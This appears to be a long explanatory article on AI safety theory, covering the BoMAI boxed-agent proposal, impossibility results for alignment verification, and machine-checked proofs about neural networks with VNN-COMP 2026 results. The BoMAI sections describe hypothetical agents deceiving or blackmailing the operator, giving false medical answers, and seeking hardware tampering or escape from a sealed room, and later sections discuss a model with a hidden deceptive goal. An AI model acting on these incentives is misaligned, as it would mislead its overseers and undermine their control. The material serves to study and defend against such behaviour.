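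The agent's plan can depend on which model it uses. Suppose an honest answer earns a reward of 0.8. A deceptive answer earns 0.7, but it tricks the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that changes the stored reward to 1.0. The agent is honest under the intended model, which values the deceptive answer at 0.7, but deceives the operator under the memory-cell model, which values it at 1.0. If the process succeeds with probability *q*, the expected reward for deception under the memory-cell model is 0.7 + 0.3*q*, which is more than 0.8 when *q* is above 1/3.

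The objective is equally myopic in both cases, because the agent maximises only what it believes to be this episode's reward. But under the memory-cell model, the size of that reward depends on events after the episode, so the agent again has a reason to influence the outside world.

### The memory penalty

Cohen and colleagues address this problem by giving a lower prior probability to world-models that use a lot of memory during an episode. They represent each model as a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. During an episode, the machine can store information on a tape with only *ℓ* cells. Between episodes it can use an unlimited tape, but it can't output rewards. A model's prior probability is proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1, so each extra cell multiplies the prior by *β*. The 2021 version also counts the machine's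 internal states, because these can store information too.

During an episode, the intended model only has to keep track of the room, since the room determines the next text and reward. Once the episode is over, it can calculate what happened outside. The memory-cell model has to calculate those outside events during the episode as well, because the reward it outputs depends on what the operator will do after leaving. It should therefore need more cells of the limited tape.

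If the memory-cell model needs 20 more cells and *β* = ½, the penalty favours the intended model by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. That advantage lasts as long as the two models make the same predictions about what actually happens.

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if the reward it predicts for an episode doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. The intended model is benign and the memory-cell model is not. Their main safety theorem, Eventual Benignity, is

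lim P(there is an episode *i*₀ after which the agent's chosen model is always benign) = 1 as *β* → 0

Designers can make the probability of eventual, permanent benignity as close to 1 as they like by making the memory penalty strict enough.

The proof has three steps:

1. Combine all the models that need more memory than the true one into a single weighted average. The probability that the evidence favours this average over the truth by a factor of *c* or more infinitely often is at most 1/*c*. If *β* is small enough, the true model's head start outweighs that factor. With *c* = 1,000, there is then at least a 99.9 per cent chance that the agent eventually stops choosing models that need more memory than the true one.
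2. Show that the agent's chosen model eventually predicts the results of its own behaviour accurately.
3. Assume that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. A chosen model that is accurate and needs no more memory than the true one must then be benign.

A stricter penalty also lowers the prior probability of the true model, and the proof's upper limit on exploration is inversely proportional to that probability. If the true model needs 1,000 cells, halving *β* raises the limit by a factor of roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent may need far less help from the mentor than the limit allows, but the theorem gives a weaker guarantee of how soon it can do without that help.

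### Testing the assumptions

The theorems require the true environment to be on the agent's list of world-models, and the mentor's true behaviour to be on a similar list of policies. Designers could ensure this by including every computable possibility, provided that the world and the mentor are computable. But the agent would then have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives, which is why Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "wildly intractable". Planning is also impractical because the number of action sequences the algorithm examines grows exponentially with the length of the episode, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in the online discussion. With 100 yes-or-no choices, there are about 10³⁰ sequences.

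Cohen replied that a practical version could search only some of these sequences, but that researchers would have to check whether each approximation preserved the safety property. Nobody has shown that a neural network would preserve it. Training a network doesn't involve listing world-models, assigning them prior probabilities and choosing the most probable one, so there is no obvious place to apply the memory penalty. BoMAI exists only as mathematics, although researchers have trained networks with MONA, another method that uses a short horizon.

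The assumption in the third step of the proof is plausible because modelling both the room and the outside world should take more memory than modelling the room alone. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks with a public leaderboard. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median and compared the width of its widest layer with the number of variables describing the task. The widest layers had 8 to 24 units for tasks with two to four variables, and 400 and 1,600 units for two tasks with 24 variables.

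This is weak evidence, and Cohen and colleagues present it only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption. The two largest tasks have the same number of variables, so that number can't explain why one network is four times as wide as the other. A programmer may choose a wider network than a task needs, and a network that selects good actions doesn't necessarily model its environment. As a better test, Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it. But a trend across examples couldn't prove the assumption, because it must hold for every accurate model that isn't benign, including models that don't correspond to anything recognisable in the world.

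The theorem doesn't apply if the agent can affect the outside world during an episode, so Cohen and colleagues propose a room far stricter than an ordinary sandbox. In their design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by two layers of near-vacuum and two concrete boxes, with a metal cage to block radio waves. The computer is built into a concrete wall where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum layer, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure.

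Vibrations are the hardest problem, because something solid has to hold up the glass box. Cohen and colleagues suggest cancelling them and masking what remains with random noise, but they don't claim to have solved the engineering. Their design would limit the information that escapes to some chosen number of bits, while the causal influence diagram assumes that none escapes.

The proof assumes that the computer runs the algorithm correctly. Cohen and colleagues note that all results in computer science make this assumption, but it is less routine here because an agent with the memory-cell model would try to get the computer tampered with. They specify a formally verified operating system with no outside connection, which guards against some software faults but not against somebody changing the hardware after an episode.

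### Before the limit

The safety theorem covers every episode after *i*₀, but it doesn't give a value for *i*₀ or a way to recognise when the agent has reached it. Before then, the agent could be using a model that isn't benign. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to be dangerous, because mentors could teach the agent early on that opening the door ends its reward, and it would probably learn this long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They acknowledge that this argument isn't a proof.

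The early draft shows that a guarantee in the limit may mean little in practice. It penalised world-models for computing time rather than memory, but it didn't count the time needed to write the model down. Christiano pointed out in the online discussion that a model could therefore include a table of predictions for the first *N* episodes with almost no penalty. By his estimate, the penalty would have no effect until *N* exceeded BB(10¹²). BB is the busy beaver function, the longest that a program of a given size can run before it stops, and it eventually grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Cohen maintained that the original theorem was technically correct, but he agreed that this was a serious problem and changed the prior, and the published version penalises memory instead.

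Christiano also questioned whether the theorem needed special protection against the memory-cell model. If the agent acts on a false model, the results will contradict the model's predictions and make the model less probable. The agent can therefore make this mistake only a finite number of times, which is enough for a theorem about the limit. Cohen answered that he wanted a proof that didn't rely on dangerous behaviour along the way. Christiano replied that the theorem didn't establish that much, and that other features of the world could cause the same problem as the memory cell.

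Christiano is right that the theorem allows any finite number of mistakes, but trial and error is a poor substitute for the penalty. The agent would learn from a failed attempt to tamper that its model was wrong. But a successful attempt would violate the theorem's assumption that the computer has not been tampered with, so the theorem would no longer apply.

### The operator inside the room

Even with a benign world-model, BoMAI maximises the operator's reward, so it has an incentive to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Christiano objected that people using such a system would quickly fall behind in a world full of less restricted AI advisers. Cohen and colleagues reply that such deception isn't catastrophic, so people can keep adjusting the system until it works. For example, if one of the agent's proposals turned out to be faulty, a better-informed team could ask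 it for the strongest argument against its next proposal.

Wei Dai, another commenter, noted that the rule about leaving the room can reward false answers. Suppose the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, giving it would make the operator leave, which would reduce the reward for every remaining step to 0. The agent would get more reward by answering no. Cohen accepted that BoMAI suits only tasks that an operator can judge without leaving. He also agreed that the operator could give a single reward that ends the episode, which would remove the agent's incentive to prolong the conversation.

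Dai also pointed out that an agent called "benign" might still manipulate the operator's mind to get the maximum reward. Cohen confirmed that the theorem offers no guarantee about what happens to the operator. The published title uses "unambitious" instead of "benign", though "benign" remains the technical term for a world-model.

Manipulating the operator could have effects outside the room even if the agent has no incentive to cause them. Dai's example was a bad but extremely persuasive idea that the operator spreads to people outside. Cohen thought such a catastrophe unlikely because the agent would select ideas for their effect on the operator, not for their ability to spread. This makes an accidental catastrophe less likely than deliberate harm, but the theorem doesn't cover accidental effects.

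Another commenter argued that the design might be safe because the operator is easy to manipulate. An agent that can get full reward by manipulating one person has no reason to attempt anything harder. Making the operator more resistant would make the agent more useful, but it would also make other routes to reward, such as interfering with the electronics, more attractive. Cohen disagreed, arguing that safety depends on whether the room is secure. He suggested adding a second person who watches the operator and can cancel the reward if anything looks suspicious. Cohen's reply holds if the room is secure, because the agent gains nothing outside it, but if there is an undiscovered leak, a resistant operator could give the agent more reason to find it.

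Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail a more serious concern than deception. The agent could threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. They think such a threat would have little force, because the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving the room. This assumes the operator would recognise which actions were part of the threat.

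They also propose two variants designed to produce correct answers. One uses debate, in which two agents argue for opposite answers to a question and the operator chooses between them. Each agent has a reason to expose the other's errors, and both lose if the door opens before the debate is over. Debate helps only if exposing a misleading argument is easier than making one, an assumption Dai questioned in the online discussion.

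The other variant is closer to an oracle. After reading the agent's text, the operator states a probability *p* that some described event will happen. The agent scores log *p* if the event happens and log(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, so it does best by helping the operator predict accurately. If the event happens, the agent scores −0.11 when the operator's probability was 0.9 and −2.30 when it was 0.1 (using natural logarithms). The agent treats the record of events as unaffected by its actions, so it has no reason to rig the outcome. This variant still needs the sealed room, because without it the agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

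## Results that say no general guarantee is possible

The safety theorem for BoMAI covers a single design. A program that could correctly report whether any given AI system is safe would be far more useful. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that no such checker can exist for computer programs in general, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 extend this conclusion to AI alignment. The classical theorems behind these papers are sound, but some of the new conclusions go beyond what the papers prove.

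### From the halting problem to Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program *D* could. Someone could then write a program *G* that runs *D* on a copy of *G*'s own code, then loops forever if *D* predicts that *G* will stop, and stops if *D* predicts that *G* will loop. *D* is wrong about *G* either way, so *D* can't exist.

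Now suppose a company has a checker that correctly labels every program safe or unsafe, where an unsafe program is one that at some point sends a file to an unapproved destination. To find out whether some program *M* stops, the company could write a new program with two steps:

1. Run *M* internally, without letting it send anything.
2. If *M* stops, send a file to an unapproved destination.

The new program is unsafe if *M* stops and safe if *M* runs forever. The checker could therefore tell whether any given *M* stops. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve, so no such checker exists.

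Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how the code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. No algorithm can correctly decide such a property for every program. The theorem isn't specific to alignment. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses it to show that no algorithm can correctly certify which agents count as artificial general intelligence (AGI).

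Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI assistant writes and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper must base every verdict on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If a program breaks a prohibition, the step at which it does so is such evidence. But no rulebook can supply such evidence for every program that never breaks the prohibition.

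Other rules are harder still, because no procedure can confirm all their violations either. One requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives, and another requires every customer to get an answer eventually. A long wait doesn't confirm a violation of the second rule, because the customer may still get an answer.

Pérez-Acle also gives a specific program whose safety nobody can currently certify. It searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, is that no such number exists. The program passes every test of up to a million steps, but proving that it is safe would mean proving the conjecture.

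### The cost of checking a fixed network

Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited time and memory. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, acknowledges that deployed language models don't fit this description, because they have finite numerical precision and a fixed context window, which limits how much text they can process at once. Someone could in principle check such a model by trying every input, but this would take too much computation.

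The best-known hardness result concerns ReLU networks, in which each neuron passes on its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm a solution to any problem in NP, but most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every case of any NP-complete problem, the hardest kind in NP. Here a solution is an input that makes the network violate the property. Running the network on that input quickly confirms the violation, but finding the input, or proving that none exists, may take exponentially long.

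A logic puzzle shows where the difficulty comes from. The puzzle has many conditions such as "A or B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies them all. A network can represent each letter as an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For each condition, it computes

max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)

which is 0 if at least one of the letters is true and 1 if all three are false. (For "not A", it uses 1 − *a* in place of *a*.) For each letter, it also computes *a* − max(0, 2*a* − 1), which is 0 only if *a* is exactly 0 or 1. The network's output is the sum of all these terms. None of them can be negative, so the output is 0 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. Proving that the output is always above 0 means proving that the puzzle has no solution, and a puzzle with 300 letters has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations.

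Transformers can be harder to check. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues that checking simple properties of one simplified type of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025), a preprint, goes much further. It presents five mathematical arguments, says that each one alone shows alignment is impossible, and claims that the results still hold if a small error is allowed. The difficulty of checking a network can't support that conclusion by itself, because a network may behave as intended even if nobody can prove it.

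### Soundness, completeness and speed

The main impossibility papers from 2026, by Agarwal, Pérez-Acle, Gumbau Mezquita and Hasan, are preprints, and none includes a statement that it has passed peer review, so their premises need checking.

Agarwal calls an alignment checker *sound* if it never approves a misaligned system, *complete* if it never rejects an aligned one, and *tractable* if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. Agarwal claims that no checker can have all three properties when alignment requires correct behaviour over an open-ended range of inputs, although it can have any two. For example, a checker that approves every system is complete and tractable.

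One of the argument's two parts, the "semantic barrier", is that a sound and complete checker can't be tractable. For ReLU networks, Agarwal derives this from an NP-completeness result by Katz and colleagues, assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. For systems that can carry out any computation, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem. The claim covers every non-trivial alignment property, but the result by Katz and colleagues covers only linear properties and doesn't imply that all others are hard to check. For example, "the output is 0 when every input is 0" is a non-trivial semantic property, but running the network once is enough to check it. The semantic barrier therefore holds for some properties of ReLU networks but not all.

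The other part, the "statistical barrier", is that a sound and tractable checker can't be complete, because it can examine only finitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that has one adjustable number, *θ*. The system outputs 1 for inputs above *θ* and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if *θ* is at most 0.05. A checker that tests the inputs 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 gets identical outputs from an aligned system with *θ* = 0.04 and a misaligned one with *θ* = 0.06, so it must either approve both or reject both.

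But a checker that reads *θ* can compare it with 0.05. Agarwal's definition gives the checker the whole system, while the proof assumes that the checker sees only outputs. The statistical barrier therefore limits testing from outside, but developers can read their networks' weights. Agarwal also argues that this barrier would remain even if NP-complete problems were easy to solve. That is true for a tester that sees only outputs, but a checker that reads the weights could then verify linear properties of ReLU networks quickly.

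### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) covers both fixed systems and systems that modify their own code. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can decide whether a safety property holds for a fixed, finite system, although the search may take too long to be practical. Chess, for instance, has a finite number of positions, but no computer could examine them all.

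Gumbau Mezquita argues that the problem becomes undecidable again when a guarantee has to cover every possible finite hardware configuration. The argument rests on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. But a developer needs a guarantee only for the machines it uses, and the theorem does not rule out a proof that one particular property holds on every finite configuration.

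Gumbau Mezquita models a self-modifying system as an update rule that turns each program into a successor, and proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update changes its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after its next update, so only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

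One of the paper's own examples shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update removes every answer except the one for input 0, so no program is safe after the update. The question is therefore easy to answer for a program known to be safe beforehand, because it won't be safe afterwards. The undecidable part is whether an arbitrary program was safe before the update.

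The theorem also has conditions that many practical rules don't meet. It counts a program that never outputs anything as unsafe, but such a program satisfies the rule against sending data outside the project. The theorem also requires the update rule to turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. This condition isn't met for the data rule if a coding agent can rewrite everything about itself except the action boundary, which runs on a separate machine, because no update can then break that rule.

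Gumbau Mezquita also rejects using one AGI to supervise another. A supervisor that can fully assess a general system must be equally general, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. A weaker supervisor can inspect only a fixed part of the system's behaviour and will miss violations elsewhere. This objection is reasonable for supervisors that must judge a system in advance, but it doesn't apply to a program that checks the address of each transfer as the agent attempts it, because that program doesn't need to predict what the agent will do.

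### Kolmogorov complexity

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) looks for a limit that doesn't depend on computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*, so it is low for a million zeros and almost certainly high for a million random digits. Hasan encodes a system's input, its output and a safety policy as one string *x*, and writes *P*(*x*) for the statement that the output complies with the policy.

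The theorem is that, for any sound proof system and all sufficiently large *n*, the system can't prove a statement of the form

*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*

If there were a proof that a specific string *x* needs more than *n* = 1,000,000 bits of code to print, a program could search through all proofs until it found one like this and then print its *x*. The search program might be 10,000 bits long, plus about 20 bits to specify *n*. So about 10,020 bits of code would print a string that supposedly needs more than a million, which is a contradiction.

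Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. However, the argument shows only that the proof system can't establish that *x* is complex, a result Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974. This doesn't affect whether the system can prove *P*(*x*), that *x* complies with the policy. Suppose the policy is that the first digit of a binary string must be 0. Half of all strings comply, most of them have high complexity, and anyone can verify compliance by reading one digit. Similarly, a long log of random-looking transfers may be very complex, but a program can still confirm that every address is on the approved list. Hasan's recommendation to attach a proof of compliance to each output is sensible but doesn't depend on the theorem.

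### Two goals that fit the same tests

The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes an argument that doesn't rely on computability theory. His Scientific American opinion article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, based on his peer-reviewed paper in *AI & Society*, compares two goals a language model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth, and the other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both goals produce the same behaviour until that date, so no test before then can reveal which one the model has learned.

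Arvan argues that the same reasoning applies to research on a network's internals, because any evidence will come from a tiny share of the situations the model could face. He concludes that developers can't make models reliably aligned by technical means, and that society will have to use incentives and deterrence, as it does with people.

Arvan is right that a finite set of test results is compatible with many different goals, but this is true of all predictions from experience. Past observations can't rule out that steel will lose its strength next January, but engineers dismiss the possibility because they understand why steel is strong. They understand neural networks much less well, so Arvan's worry has more force here, though it still doesn't show that the deceptive goal is likely.

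Instead of waiting, testers can also tell a model that the date is 2 January 2026 and see whether it lies. Convincing a model that it controls a country's infrastructure is harder, and Arvan points out that no test has given a model real power of this kind. His argument concerns what people can infer from observations, so it doesn't rule out a proof about what the weights compute.

### Replies to the impossibility results

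Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out proofs about individual programs. For example, it takes one line to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops never sends a file anywhere. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues stress that the theorem is about *arbitrary* AI systems. They propose starting with components proven safe and combining them only in ways that preserve that property, which could produce infinitely many systems with a guarantee.

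Mathematicians may still be unable to prove that a particular program is safe, as the Goldbach example shows. Another program might search for a contradiction in some system of mathematical proof and perform a forbidden action only if it finds one. If the proof system is consistent, the program is safe. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that this program is safe, although a stronger system could.

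People can prove limits on what a system does even when some questions about it are undecidable. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program either, but software that rejects illegal moves ensures that the program plays only legal ones.

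A problem can be very hard in the worst case and easy in most others. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstacle to certification came from specially constructed programs, not typical ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because we can learn little from random programs about trained networks or about code from an agent trying to get past a gatekeeper. Großmann agrees that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but argues that the worst case is the right standard for a general guarantee, which has to hold in rare cases too.

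**Rejecting some safe systems.** A checker that gives up completeness can be both sound and fast. The company with the coding agent could refuse to run any script that contains a network command. This would block some harmless scripts, such as one whose network command never runs, but the agent could often rewrite them. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound rulebook of *n* bits leaves out some safe program of about *n* bits, so even a longer rulebook would be incomplete. But the gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, and it can allow or refuse the rest. This approach becomes less practical as the list leaves out more useful programs.

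**Systems that always stop.** Melo and colleagues note that an ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations for each input. If the input has *L* bits, a checker can run the network on all 2^*L* inputs and test each output with a *judge function*, a program that returns "true" if the output is acceptable for that input, so alignment with the judge function is decidable.

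Deciding the question by checking every possible state is rarely practical. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting a system to around 2⁸⁰ possible states. One computer checking a billion states a second would need about 38 million years to go through them, and a million such computers would need about 38 years.

They therefore also propose running the judge function while the network is in use. If the function rejects an output, the system returns a harmless substitute that the function accepts. The combined system then satisfies the judge function on every input, whatever the network does. The remaining difficulty is writing the function, which is easy for the data rule but not for alignment. Großmann also cites a 2026 paper by Ball and colleagues that identifies settings in which filtering a model's outputs is computationally intractable.

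Agents complicate this proposal because they run a model repeatedly, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that forces the system to stop after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest a reward with a time penalty that eventually outweighs anything the system could gain by continuing. The penalty works only if the system maximises that reward, which nobody has established for trained networks, while a counter in the surrounding software doesn't depend on that assumption. Melo and colleagues say that halting makes it decidable whether a system is aligned, but does not make the system aligned.

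### Which results apply to a trained network

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a language model with fixed weights, a limited context window and finite precision. The NP-completeness result is relevant, but only as a warning, because it describes how the computation needed for checking grows across all networks as their size increases, not how much any one network requires. A given network may have some regularity that makes a useful property easy to prove, and researchers can find out only by trying.

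Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about updates matters only if the network can rewrite itself under a rule that sometimes turns safe systems into unsafe ones. Hasan's theorem places no limit on proofs that a network's outputs comply with a policy. Agarwal's statistical barrier and Arvan's argument apply to real networks whenever people judge those networks only by their behaviour in tests.

An agent brings back some of the difficulty that a fixed network avoids. The coding agent's network is finite, but the scripts it writes could be almost any program, so a gatekeeper that reads them in advance faces the problem Pérez-Acle describes. The company can stop every script after an hour, which makes all the gatekeeper's questions decidable. Pérez-Acle proves that this does little to help a gatekeeper that must always be right, because checking some scripts will take about as long as running them for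 the full hour. Blocking unapproved transfers while the script runs takes much less computation because it requires no prediction.

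## Machine-checked proofs about trained networks

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network's weights, a region of possible inputs and a limit on the outputs, and tries to prove that every input in the region produces outputs within the limit. If it finds an input that breaks the limit, it returns that input as a counterexample.

### A network small enough to check by hand

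Consider a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The property to prove is that *y* is never more than 1.5.

*Interval propagation*, the method that needs the least computation, tracks the smallest and largest possible values through the network one layer at a time. Here *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ both lie between −1 and 1. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, so each hidden neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, and *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method treats the two neurons as independent. *y* could reach 2 only if *x*₁ exceeded *x*₂ by 1 while *x*₂ exceeded *x*₁ by 1, which is impossible.

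Splitting the problem on the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂ removes this impossible combination. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, then *h*₂ is 0 and *h*₁ is at most 1. If *x*₂ is larger, then *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is at most 1. Either way *y* is at most 1, which proves the property. No tighter bound is possible, since the inputs 1 and 0 give an output of exactly 1.

Interval bounds get looser from layer to layer, so the problem is worse in deeper networks. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced a tighter method with intervals in parts of three networks that classify digits. The final bounds hardly changed in the shallowest network, but they moved by up to 5.6 in the middle one and up to 792 in the deepest. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family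 can make "stupid mistakes" by overestimating what a network might output, but that they work well in practice.

### From two cases to 2ⁿ

A ReLU neuron is *undecided* if its input could be positive at some points in the region and negative at others. Once a verifier fixes the sign of every undecided neuron's input, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to bound. But *n* undecided neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. The example has four, and only two of them matter because the neurons can't both be on. Thirty undecided neurons can have more than a billion combinations, and such exponential growth is expected for an NP-complete problem.

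*Branch-and-bound* can avoid examining most of these combinations. It first computes a quick bound for the whole region. If the bound is too loose, it splits the region on one undecided neuron and computes a new bound for each part. It drops any part where the bound proves the property and keeps splitting the others. With 30 undecided neurons, proving the property for one part after five splits removes 2²⁵ combinations, or about 34 million. In the worst case, no part can be dropped early and the search still takes exponentially long.

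Tighter bounds mean fewer splits. A method called CROWN expresses each bound as a linear function of the network's inputs instead of a single number. For an undecided neuron whose input *z* lies between *l* and *u*, it uses

*λz* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

where *λ* is any slope between 0 and 1. In the example *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, so *h*₁ is at most ½(*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1) and *h*₂ is at most ½(*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1). When CROWN adds these together, the inputs cancel and the total is 1. It therefore proves the property without any splitting.

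The choice of slope affects the lower bound. With a slope of 1 for *h*₁ and 0 for *h*₂, the bound is *y* ≥ *x*₁ − *x*₂, which can be as low as −1. Equal slopes give the exact answer, 0. An extension called alpha-CROWN searches for good slopes. Another, beta-CROWN, builds the splits into the same calculation, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of parts at once. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN combines these methods with branch-and-bound.

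### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describes the latest edition, in which eleven teams entered thirteen tools. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem, or *instance*, consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and related instances formed a benchmark.

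A tool earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, earned nothing for running out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is at least 94 per cent likely to be right, assuming someone can detect a wrong answer. When tools disagreed, the tool that reported a violation had to produce an input that demonstrated it.

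Alpha-beta-CROWN won both tracks of the competition. In the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also come first in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools and 16 main benchmarks for that year. A year later there were 24 main benchmarks.

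The benchmarks differ greatly in size and difficulty. These are some of the winner's results, from Ladner and colleagues:

| Task | Parameters | Input numbers that vary | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image generation | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
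| Classifying images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each, advise aircraft when to turn. The first attempts to verify them took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved every instance within a limit of 116 seconds, proving 139 properties and refuting 47.

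Another benchmark tests the worst case by encoding logic puzzles as ReLU networks, much like the construction in the NP-completeness proof. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles, including the largest, which have 100 true-or-false variables and about 10³⁰ possible combinations. Even a problem built to be hard can therefore be manageable at this size.

The 94 per cent figure isn't an estimate of a verifier's chance of success on a new network, because participants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones belong in the main track. Some proposers remove easy instances, and others simplify their networks to suit the tools. On six image classifiers that researchers had trained to be verifiable, the winner solved only 38 of 60 instances, although the organisers had deliberately included many hard ones. On a set of traffic-sign networks, the tools found counterexamples but proved no properties.

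### Transformers and the size of language models

The vision transformers are the most useful comparison with language models, which use the same basic design. Transformers are harder to bound than ordinary ReLU networks because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation. The alpha-beta-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, therefore used only two or three layers, fewer attention heads (the parts that combine information from different places in the input) and a simpler replacement for one standard operation. These networks classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

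Even so, the winner solved only 62 per cent of these instances. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, but the proposers had removed most instances with counterexamples, so a false result might go undetected. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the main track, a reason for caution about its perfect score here.

Language models are far larger. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite Megatron-LM, software that researchers were using by 2020 to train language models with several billion parameters. Even a model with one billion parameters would have about 13,000 times as many as the largest of these vision transformers and seven times as many as VGGNet-16.

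Parameter count is only part of the obstacle, though. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a test network with about a billion weights, nearly all of them in a single hidden layer. The usual software would have needed 26.8 gigabytes of memory on one GPU. They reduced this to 13.5 gigabytes on each of two GPUs by dividing the weights and the bound calculations between them. In deeper networks, however, this method has to fall back on intervals for some of the bounds, which caused the large errors in the digit classifiers.

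Dividing only the stored weights across GPUs, and reassembling each layer when the calculation needed it, gave exactly the same bounds as a single GPU and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. But it saved no memory during branch-and-bound. For a small digit classifier, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes, while the adjustable slopes for all the parts being examined took up about 1.5 gigabytes.

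These experiments all used only two GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin expect diminishing returns from adding more under the second method, because each GPU still has to store all the coefficients of CROWN's linear bounds. More memory doesn't reduce the number of splits either. If each additional undecided neuron doubles the work, doubling the number of processors lets the verifier handle only one more in the same time.

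Some tools give weaker guarantees so that they can handle larger problems. NNV, for example, can use a statistical method that copes better with large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Work on language models has also begun. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint, *ZonoGPT*, in which members of another competing team work towards a method for verifying large GPT models.

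### Small regions around known inputs

Researchers study *local robustness* more than any other property. A network is locally robust at an image *x*₀ of class *c* if it assigns class *c* to every image that differs from *x*₀ by at most *ε* in each pixel value. In the vision transformer benchmark, *ε* is 1/255, so each colour value can change by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

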